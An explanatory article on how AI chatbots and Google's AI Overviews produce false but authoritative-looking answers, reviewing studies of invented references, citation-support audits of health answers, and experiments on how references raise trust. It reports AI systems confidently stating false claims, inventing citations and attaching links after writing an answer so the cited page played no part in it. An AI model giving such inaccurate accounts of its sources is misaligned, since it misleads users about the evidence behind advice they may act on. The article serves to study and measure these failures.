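# False but Authoritative-Looking AI Answers in Health, Law and Finance, and How Citations Shape Trust

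## What a chatbot answer with sources is, and how it can mislead

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples, and Google places a similar machine-written summary, the AI Overview, above its search results. People use both to ask about symptoms, tenancy disputes and pensions, which they might once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. The answers often come with links or numbered references. A link beside a sentence looks like proof that the sentence is true, but it isn't always.

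### How the text comes about

All of these products run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge body of text. The model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on the question and the text so far, and selects one. This process doesn't look up facts, but training stores a great deal of factual knowledge in the model's numerical settings, so the likely continuation is often true. False text is just as fluent because the same process produces it.

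The usual name for such output is hallucination: content that a model states as fact and that is false or has no basis in its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to two stages of training. In the first stage the model learns to imitate its training text, and they prove that errors follow even if every training sentence is true. The proof compares writing with an easier job, sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and plausible errors into two piles. Any language model can do that sorting if it accepts the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. Its error rate as a writer then obeys

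error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the training text over the accepted statements. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot sort right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore write wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of them wrong at this stage. An obscure drug interaction plausibly has something of the same character: no pattern leads to it, and few pages mention it.

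In the second stage, developers train the model further to give good answers, and they judge progress largely by tests. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure from human feedback, because the people who rate answers often prefer a confident one to a hedged one, and the model learns that preference in training.

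### Two routes to a citation

A model without access to documents can still produce a reference by generating a likely author, title and journal, just as it generates any other text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web search by giving them passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asking for the missing one. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. When the reference did lead to a real paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. The prompt demanded a complete reference, and the pool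 included some very small models, so a patient with an everyday question should not expect these rates.

Models seem to invent more references on topics with little training data, as the birthday argument predicts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 28% to 29% of its references on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 6% on major depression.

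The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds documents and then writes an answer from them. In a guide for website owners announced in May, Google (2026) describes how this works in Search. The system runs several related searches at once (a question about a weedy lawn might trigger "best herbicides for lawns"), reviews the pages it finds, and shows links to pages that support the response.

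*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that write the answer first and then search for pages to attach, so the links cannot reflect where the answer came from. Other systems give the model the pages first and have it write the citations along with the sentences. Those links may record the true source, but this is not guaranteed. In an earlier web page, *AI features and your website*, Google wrote that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", which leaves open whether a given link informed the sentence beside it.

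Retrieval does not reliably stop models from inventing citations either. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of the citations they generated were invalid, depending on the model, and that online search had no consistent effect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found that models with web access invented references.

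### How a citation can fail

The claim "You can safely take ibuprofen for a week while you are on Tarvolin" is an invented example. Tarvolin is a fictional blood-pressure tablet, and the sources below are also fictional.

| Failure | What stands behind the link |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A 2023 article in a real pharmacy journal, which never published it |
| The source is off the topic | A real article about ibuprofen after knee surgery |
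| The source does not contain the claim | The Tarvolin leaflet, which covers alcohol and grapefruit but not ibuprofen |
| The source contradicts the claim | The leaflet, which lists ibuprofen among the medicines to avoid |
| The source is unreliable | A supplement seller's blog that has the claim word for word and no evidence for it |
| The link came after the answer | A leaflet that does support the claim, but that played no part in the writing of it |

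Most rows have real cases. One model in the test by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with a database number that led to an orthodontics paper. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI Overviews on health questions, describes a parent who asks whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head. The overview's instruction to keep the child awake appeared in none of the cited pages. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts a case of an unreliable source from February 2025, when an AI Overview presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact and cited the joke. Google attributes some lapses of this kind to "data voids", searches for which the web has little good material.

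Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to click the links and to check important information in more than one place. Clicking a link immediately shows whether the article is missing or irrelevant. Reading a linked leaflet carefully shows whether it omits or contradicts what the answer says. Deciding whether to trust a blog takes some judgement about sources, which a worried person may not have at the time. Users can't tell from reading a source whether the chatbot added the link after writing the answer.

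### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues, who have studied this last failure, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the system also retrieved that document and it had a causal influence on the claim. For example, almost any model will answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, with or without documents. If it then cites a page that gives Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct, but the output looks the same whether or not the page influenced the answer. The researchers call it post-rationalization when the page had no influence.

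To detect it, they took a few words from a statement written by a model called Command-R+, pasted them into a passage that did not support the statement, and asked the question again. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract overstates this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is a share of doctored passages in one test of one model, not of the citations that model ordinarily produces.

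Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model and added the missing control, a run with nothing planted. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved to the doctored passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control mattered most when the answer already cited the doctored passage for another sentence. The model kept citing those passages every time even with nothing planted, so counting citations without the control would have suggested a large effect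 that did not exist.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) took a different approach. It replaced a detail such as a date throughout the retrieved passages and checked whether the answer changed with it. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims still gave the original value, which means it came from the model's memory. This share is a rough estimate, since in one model it ranged from 4.6% to 16.3% depending on how far the false date was from the true one. The four larger models put a citation on 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as on claims that did come from the passages. An automatic checker that compared claims with passages did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory. This was partly because the checker was weak, since the edited passages no longer contained the claimed value and it should have detected the mismatch.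 But in ordinary use the cited page and the model's memory will usually agree, and then even a perfect checker could not tell that a claim came from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one small model for the mechanism. They swapped internal signals between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and watched what happened to the tendency to add a citation. It depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, a shallow match that can run alongside the writing of the answer rather than growing out of it.

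All of this evidence comes from short factual questions, and mostly from small open models, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often it happens when people ask a commercial chatbot medical questions. For someone who opens the link, it is also the mildest failure in the table, because a reliable leaflet that supports the claim can still be relied on. But when a chatbot chooses a page because it matches a sentence already written, the citation is weak evidence that the sentence was checked, and the same search results may have included a page that disagrees.

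### Grounding, accuracy and what to divide by

Grounding here means whether the cited page supports the statement attached to it, although Google's guide uses the word for the retrieval technique itself. Accuracy means whether the statement is right by the best available knowledge, regardless of the citation. The joke about the bees was grounded but false. A true statement can also be ungrounded, for example when its link is dead.

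Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the grounding of AI Overviews and their scores for accuracy and completeness, which were based on criteria that physicians had written for each question. The correlation was 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match. Overviews with no sources earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with sources earned 39.2%. In a subset of shorter questions, there was a weak correlation of 0.06. Checking an overview's citations is therefore no substitute for checking its medical content.

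Percentages for grounding also depend on the denominator. Suppose an answer has ten statements, eight of them cited, and the cited pages support six of those eight. Then 75% of cited statements have support, but only 60% of all statements do. If the developer simply deletes the two bad links, the first figure rises to 100% and the second stays at 60%, and the reader has gained no evidence. The gap is wide in practice. An automatic classifier found support for 5,735 statements in the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected. That is 47% of the cited statements it could score, 33% once the uncited factual statements join the count, and 24% of everything, headings and pleasantries included. (The classifier was stricter than human coders, so all three are probably too low.)

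Refusals can also lower the measured rate of invented references. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were invented.

### From a wrong answer to harm

Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause, and disinformation as misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. A dose that a chatbot hallucinates is misinformation but not disinformation, because no one meant to deceive. Someone who uses a chatbot to mass-produce claims about fake cures is spreading disinformation, even though the text may look identical.

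Trust is how credible a person says an answer is, and reliance is acting on the answer or adopting it as one's own. Experiments find that citations can raise trust, but a person may rate an answer as highly credible and still call a pharmacist, or doubt it and take the tablet anyway because it is the middle of the night.

A simple product keeps the steps apart. It is a bookkeeping device and comes from no published study:

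expected harm = people exposed × chance the answer is wrong × chance a wrong answer is believed × chance a believed one is acted on × chance that acting does harm

To use invented numbers, if a million people each get an answer from a chatbot, 10% of the answers are wrong, 50% of the people who get a wrong answer believe it, 20% of those believers act on it, and 5% of those who act are harmed, then 500 people are harmed. Halving any one factor halves the total, so a warning label that halves belief in wrong answers would prevent as much harm as halving the model's error rate, provided the other factors stay the same.

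| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| People exposed | Usage surveys, and counts of how often a search returns an AI summary |
| Answer is wrong | Expert grading of answers; citation audits only indirectly |
| Wrong answer is believed | Experiments on trust, and surveys of who accepts false health claims |
| Believed answer is acted on | Experiments in which people make a decision, and records of what they did |
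| Acting does harm | Case reports and court records |

Exposure to AI answers is the easiest step to establish. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues submitted, though these were benchmark questions and longer than most searches. Harm is the hardest step to establish. A case report can prove that one patient read the advice, followed it and was harmed, but it can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many others read the same advice and came to no harm.

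It is also unsafe to multiply figures from separate studies, because each factor is a probability that depends on the step before, and the errors people believe most readily may not be the dangerous ones. The product leaves out people who act on an answer they doubt and people who reject a correct one. It also measures gross harm rather than the harm the chatbot added. The person who took ibuprofen on a chatbot's word might otherwise have found the same advice on the supplement seller's blog, so the added harm depends on what that person would have read or done without the chatbot.

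## Audits of whether cited pages support the answers

To measure how often citations fail, researchers put a fixed set of questions to a chatbot or search engine, save the answers, and compare them with the cited pages. These audits involve choices at every step, and those choices can change the result by tens of percentage points. In one 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages failed to support about 43% of statements; in another that year, the figure was 11%.

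### How an audit works

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early automated audit called SourceCheckup. The researchers took 1,200 web pages from Mayo Clinic, UpToDate (a reference site for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write one question about each page. They then put the questions to five systems and asked for a short answer with a list of sources.

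GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic condition have documented disease from iron overload. This became two statements because a page might support only one of the numbers. A program downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page, so an answer with three statements and two links needed six comparisons. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it.

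To check GPT-4's judgments, three doctors independently labelled 284 pairs of statements and pages. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time. On average, the doctors agreed with one another less often than that, so some of the remaining 12% is probably due to ambiguity about what "supports" means.

Audits can count supported statements or fully supported answers, and the two give very different numbers. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with two statements has a 49% chance of being fully supported, and an answer with five has a 17% chance. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the audit, reports both kinds of figure for seven models and 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not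 fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) mistakenly give the 50% to 90% range as a share of statements, which makes the chatbots look much worse than the audit found.

In the 2024 version of SourceCheckup, models without web search gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search did not invent links, but about 30% of its statements were still not supported by the pages it cited.

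Some audits test only whether a tool can identify the right source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes one such test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. According to Aral and colleagues, the tools named the wrong source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. The tools also seldom declined to answer when they could not find the article. However, few patients use AI tools to find the source of a quotation.

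The Tow Center test checks whether AI tools find the right source, and SourceCheckup checks whether cited sources support the answer. Neither checks whether a source is adequate for what the reader intends to do, a question that *When fluency outpaces provenance* raises. For instance, a page about adults can be a poor guide to dosing a child.

### Health questions in AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues tried to measure both the medical quality of answers and how well the cited pages supported them. Over three days in September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots. Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each conversation. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after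 a missed one.

Google returned 3,481 overviews, and the 3,474 with usable text contained 24,060 statements, defined as paragraphs or bullet points with their own group of links. About half, 12,175, had a citation that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual but had no citation, and 17.8% were headings or conversational text. For the remaining 10.9%, the software could not read at least one cited page and found no support in the pages it could read.

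HallOumi, a freely available classifier, checked the statements against the pages they cited. It divided each page into overlapping passages and computed the probability that each passage implied a given sentence. A sentence passed if this probability reached 50% for any passage, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. On this test, 47.1% of the checkable statements passed.

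To find out how far to trust that number, two people checked 100 of the statements by hand:

| | HallOumi accepted | HallOumi rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found support | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People found no support | 3 | 30 | 33 |

HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones, a specificity of 90.9%. Since it missed real support much more often than it imagined support, 47.1% is too low. The statements it accepts are a mixture of correct and mistaken acceptances:

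observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists use to correct disease counts for an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 ≈ 0.567

If 567 of 1,000 statements have support, HallOumi correctly accepts 76.1% of them, or about 432. It also wrongly accepts 9.1% of the other 433, or about 39. The total is about 471, or 47.1%, which matches the rate the researchers observed.

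The corrected figure of 56.7% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction rests on only 100 statements. The two people judged different statements, so their rate of agreement is unknown. The formula also assumes that HallOumi's error rates are the same for every kind of health question. Even at the top of the interval, nearly a third of the checkable statements would lack support. Including the uncited factual statements lowers the corrected share with support to about 40%.

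Overviews on riskier questions were more likely to have no sources. The share without any was 6.4% for low-risk questions, 8.1% for medium and 17.6% for high. The researchers assigned the risk levels from HealthBench's themes, and "high" covers emergencies as well as questions where an answer with too little detail could leave out something crucial. Question length may explain part of the pattern. The questions that got no sources averaged 73.5 words, against 40.5 for the others. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares without sources were 4.3% for low risk, 6.5% for medium and 7.5% for high. People who write long, detailed questions might therefore be the least likely to get a link, whatever the risk.

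To assess medical quality, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the overviews using the physicians' marking schemes. In a check on HealthBench's own data, the model agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They lost points for omissions as well as errors, so the score does not mean that 62% of their content was wrong. They earned 54.2% on accuracy and only 21.6% on completeness, and even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for omissions. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written their schemes for somewhat longer chatbot answers.

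The figure on harmful content is more worrying. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid. For example, a physician might have warned against advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of those overviews, 22.2% contained at least one such claim, and the rate was highest, at 35.4%, for questions that called for a detailed answer. The overviews containing these claims made up about 13% of all those graded, but the rest may contain errors that no one thought to list. The overviews did better on emergencies, where 94.9% of the 413 relevant ones told the reader to get care with the right urgency.

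The results also depend heavily on what graders look for. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. But when the marking scheme also named a particular error, 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check contained it.

In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, how well the cited pages supported an answer had almost no relationship to the answer's medical quality. They suggest that the cited pages may be out of date, that the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or that the system may attach links after writing, but their data can't separate these explanations. Another possible explanation is that most of the points lost for medical quality were for omissions, while a citation check examines only what an answer contains. An overview can have a perfect source for every sentence and still fail to mention the symptom that should send someone to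 hospital. Catching such omissions requires grading the answers themselves, as in the study of five chatbots described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The audit's measurements of support and quality are also both noisy, which would hide a modest relationship.

### Why another audit found only 11%

In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in the United States, and 7,583 of them returned an overview. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overviews into single claims and compared 98,020 of these with the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, while a cited page contradicted 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without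 entering orbit. The cited pages disagreed with one another about another 1.4% of the claims, and the retrieved text did not mention 7.0%.

The two audits differed in nearly every respect:

| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health questions, median 31 words | Trending searches, about half on sport |
| Unit | Paragraph or bullet point | Single fact |
| Pages consulted | Only those attached to the statement | Every page the overview cites |
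| Advice to the reader | Counted | Left out |
| Unreadable pages | Statement set aside unless another page supports it | Claim can count as unsupported |
| Checker | Stricter than people | Close to people, slightly lenient |
| Without support | 43%, after correction | 11% |

Health was the best-supported category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with support for 94.8% of claims, although it contained only 74 overviews. Restricting the comparison to health therefore widens the gap, so health being a harder subject than sport doesn't explain it.

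The difficulty of the questions may matter more than the subject. In the HealthBench sample, HallOumi accepted 52.2% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex. Agnoli and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation by Oumi, HallOumi's maker, in which the classifier accepted 67% of statements in overviews on other questions. Changing the questions can therefore shift the rate by about 20 points, but a large difference remains.

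The checkers can't account for the rest. The correction already adjusts for HallOumi's strictness. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each of its five categories, and Grok's label matched theirs on 98. In the other two, Grok overstated the support. Even if there was no support at all in either case, scaling up those two errors would add only about four and a half points to the 11%.

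The gap between the results is harder to explain given how each team handled pages it could not read, which should have narrowed the gap. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so they counted a claim supported only by a video as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site was supported there, the 11% would fall to 5.3%. Pages that change by the hour caused a similar problem. Only 48% of climate claims had support, mostly because the overviews gave live weather figures and the forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler visited.

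Agnoli and colleagues, on the other hand, excluded a statement if one of its pages was unreadable and the others didn't support it. This favors Google, because a statement with an unreadable page could be counted only as a success. Counting all 2,618 excluded statements as failures would have lowered HallOumi's rate from 47.1% to 38.8%, while counting them all as successes would have raised it to 56.5%.

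The more promising explanations are which pages each team consulted and what it counted as a claim. Suppose an overview cites eight pages and puts the wrong link beside a true sentence about blood pressure, but another of the eight supports it. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported, while Agnoli and colleagues would not. The treatment of advice could matter just as much in medicine, because advice is often the part of an answer about illness that a reader will act on. Xu and colleagues told Grok to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations to the reader, so their audit would have excluded the unsupported instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which Agnoli and colleagues caught.

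So both figures could be right. The 11% is closer to how often an overview contains a factual claim that none of its sources backs. The 43% is closer to how often someone who clicks the link beside a piece of health information won't find that information on the linked page. We can't tell how much each difference contributes, because neither team ran its method on the other's answers. Both have published their data, so another researcher could do this fairly easily.

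### The quality of the cited pages

Researchers have also compared the reliability of cited pages with that of ordinary search results, and their findings seem to contradict each other. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search returns, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse.

Both studies relied on existing ratings of websites. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts media outlets into high, medium and low credibility, and merged the lower two groups. The ratings covered only 18.7% of the sites cited in AI overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues used a score called PC1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. PC1 scores were available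 for 60.4% of the links in overviews, averaging 0.732, and for 48.6% of the other links on the first page of results, averaging 0.611.

Xu and colleagues present their finer scale as an advance on the coarse categories, but the choice of ratings can't fully explain their result, because the overviews were still clearly ahead when they repeated the comparison with factuality ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The definition of ordinary search probably matters more. Their crawler saved about 32 links per results page, and half of them led to social media and other sites with user posts, against 14.2% of the links in overviews. Few people read that far down. The overviews' sources scored lower than the first ordinary result, at 0.740 against 0.777. They were still slightly behind the first three results, there was almost no difference over the first five, and the overviews scored higher only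 when the comparison covered the first ten.

That fits well with what Agnoli and colleagues found on health questions, where they compared the overviews' sources with the top five results. They scored pages on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites. The overviews' sources did worse on four:

- whether an identifiable expert or an official or academic institution stands behind the page
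- whether the page discloses funding and conflicts of interest
- whether it carries a date
- whether it gives references

Pages in overviews and the top results did equally well on naming a qualified author and on presenting the page as a supplement to a doctor's advice. The differences were all small. The largest was in expert or institutional authority, where pages in overviews averaged 0.59 and the top results averaged 0.64. The difference in references disappeared for shorter questions.

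Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but only 4.7% of the overviews' sources, and the UK's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the sources. The commercial publishers WebMD and Healthline both had slightly larger shares in the overviews, while sites of the US National Institutes of Health made up about 12% of both. Only 44.4% of the top five results appeared among the overview's sources.

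None of these scores measures whether a page is correct. The health checklists cover visible signs of good practice, and a supplement seller can easily add a date, a reference list and a disclosure statement. Overviews whose sources showed more of the signs on one checklist scored very slightly worse on the physicians' marking schemes.

Links to advertising are a more direct danger than missing dates. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots' answers to questions about stem cells, such as whether they can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism. Clinics in several countries sell stem-cell treatments for these conditions without good evidence that they work. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues put 540 queries to six chatbots, with locations set to five cities in Canada, the United States, Britain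 and France. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

For-profit providers supplied 53% of such links for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini and 24% for ChatGPT, but 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The low rates for some chatbots suggest that the problem doesn't simply reflect what is on the web. Still, sellers influence what a search can find. Among the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that no one had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics had published pages about stem cells only to attract search traffic.

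These figures count links and don't measure the quality of the answers. A chatbot might cite a clinic's page while warning that the treatment is unproven. The researchers also chose a subject with unusually aggressive marketing. But a chatbot that repeats a clinic's exaggerated claim and links to the clinic would pass a check of whether the cited page supports the answer.

### How often people meet these answers

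How much this matters depends partly on how often AI answers appear. Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025, so that any change would come from Google rather than from users' habits. In all, they collected 2.8 million search results from 243 countries. AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. In the United States, the share of these searches that returned one rose from 42% to 67%.

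The share of queries that returned an AI answer rose most sharply for Covid, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues connect this with an executive order against government pressure on online speech, which Donald Trump signed on the first day of his second term, and they describe the change as happening almost overnight. Their data can't show how quickly it happened, because they collected results in October and November 2024 and not again until late August 2025. The sample also contained only 74 Covid queries. The figures do suggest that Google had held back AI answers on Covid and then stopped, though the reason is unknown. In the same countries, exposure to AI answers on health in general grew by 42%, from a starting point of 51%.

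When overviews on Covid did appear, only half of them showed any references, compared with 92% on other subjects.

Differences in wording can explain why the share of health searches that return an AI overview varies so much between studies. An overview appeared for 26.6% of the trending health searches submitted by Xu and colleagues, 58% of the health queries run worldwide by Aral and colleagues, and 96.4% of the HealthBench questions. Trending searches are often only a name or a couple of words. Across all subjects, Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Searches beginning with "how" returned one 84.3% of the time. Someone who describes their symptoms and asks what to do will almost certainly get an AI answer, while someone who types only the name of a drug may well not.

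### Chatbots that do not always search

Newer audits of chatbots face an extra complication, because a chatbot may answer without searching. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of questions about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through the companies' interfaces for software developers. With search available, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini used it for 50.3% of the requests. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash returned evidence of a search for 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar, which always searches, for 100%. When GPT-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers averaged more than 1,300 characters and had no citations, so an audit that looked only at cited statements would leave them out.

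The same study compared the models with the public products. Through the developer interface, GPT-5.4-mini cited 21 sites in English, and the top ten accounted for 97.4% of its citations. ChatGPT cited 641 sites, and its top ten accounted for 52.0%. Gemini and Sonar were much closer to the corresponding products. Many audits use developer interfaces because they are cheaper and easier to automate, but for ChatGPT at least, the results may be a poor guide to what the public sees.

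*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in the share of retrieved pages that were cited. On the chat platforms, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. In separate tests of individual models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7% and Grok 4.3 cited 25.5%. The models in this study and in *Sources of Truth* came out before autumn 2026, so neither study shows how well cited pages support the answers of the latest chatbots.

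A low citation rate isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the pages a search returns are useless. But most audits check only the pages an answer cites. If ChatGPT retrieves thirty pages about a drug interaction and cites four that call it harmless, the answer will pass even if some of the other twenty-six advise against the combination.

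## Experiments on citations, trust and checking

A link can make an answer more convincing even to people who never open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, draw on two explanations. One is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for people's habit of following what others do or approve of. A numbered reference suggests that someone besides the chatbot supports the claim. The other builds on an idea they take from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, that trusting people means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. On this view, being able to check a link reassures people, so most never do, and those who do check already have doubts.

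If links raise trust through social proof, five should raise it more than one, but if people trust an answer because they could check it, one link may be enough. Under either explanation, a bad link should raise trust as much as a good one until somebody looks at it.

### The same text with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions. Five questions were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four were about inflation policy, jobs that AI might replace, vaccines for adults and the harms of climate change.

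Li and Aral randomly assigned people to one of six designs, all of which used the same wording for each answer. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the text laid out like an ordinary Google result and was told that it did not come from AI. The other four groups saw the AI answer with clickable references, with coloured highlighting, with a line giving the percentage of users who had found it helpful, or after a short explanation of how AI search works.

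Participants then rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings. They also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the difference between each design and the plain AI answer, in points on the scale. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if the design had no effect.

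| Design | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.043 (0.272) | +0.141 (0.024) |
| References | +0.091 (0.030) | +0.121 (0.044) |
| Highlighting | −0.157 (under 0.01) | −0.179 (0.002) |
| "Users found this helpful" | +0.018 (0.640) | +0.022 (0.676) |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.011 (0.766) | +0.011 (0.852) |

References raised trust slightly, by 0.091 points. Raising one of the five ratings by a point raises a person's average by 0.2, so the gain is the same as if a little under half of the readers had raised one rating by a point and nothing else had changed.

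The evidence is also weaker than the paper's main results suggest. Those results give p-values below 0.001 for references, but the analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as separate observations, even though each person supplied nine. The p-values in the table come from a stricter check, in which Li and Aral randomly shuffled people among the groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced such a difference. Based on the p-value of 0.030, the true effect of references on trust probably lies between 0.01 and 0.17. The stricter check also undermines the claim that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results, because that difference could easily be due to chance. However, people were more willing to share the text when they believed it came from ordinary search.

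### When a link is bad

Li and Aral tampered with some of the links shown to the group that saw references. Each participant saw seven answers, three of which had one bad link among the good ones. Depending on the answer, the bad link was either broken (five of the seven) or led to an irrelevant page (the other two). Answers with a bad link scored 0.021 lower on trust and 0.008 lower on willingness to share, but neither difference was significant.

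Li and Aral's result is consistent with their conclusion that references raise trust equally whether or not they are valid, but doesn't establish it. By their shuffling test, the loss from a bad link could plausibly be as large as 0.07, which would cancel most of the gain. For irrelevant links, the type that matters most when a real page doesn't support a medical claim, they had only two questions and a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment can't show what happens when every reference is bad.

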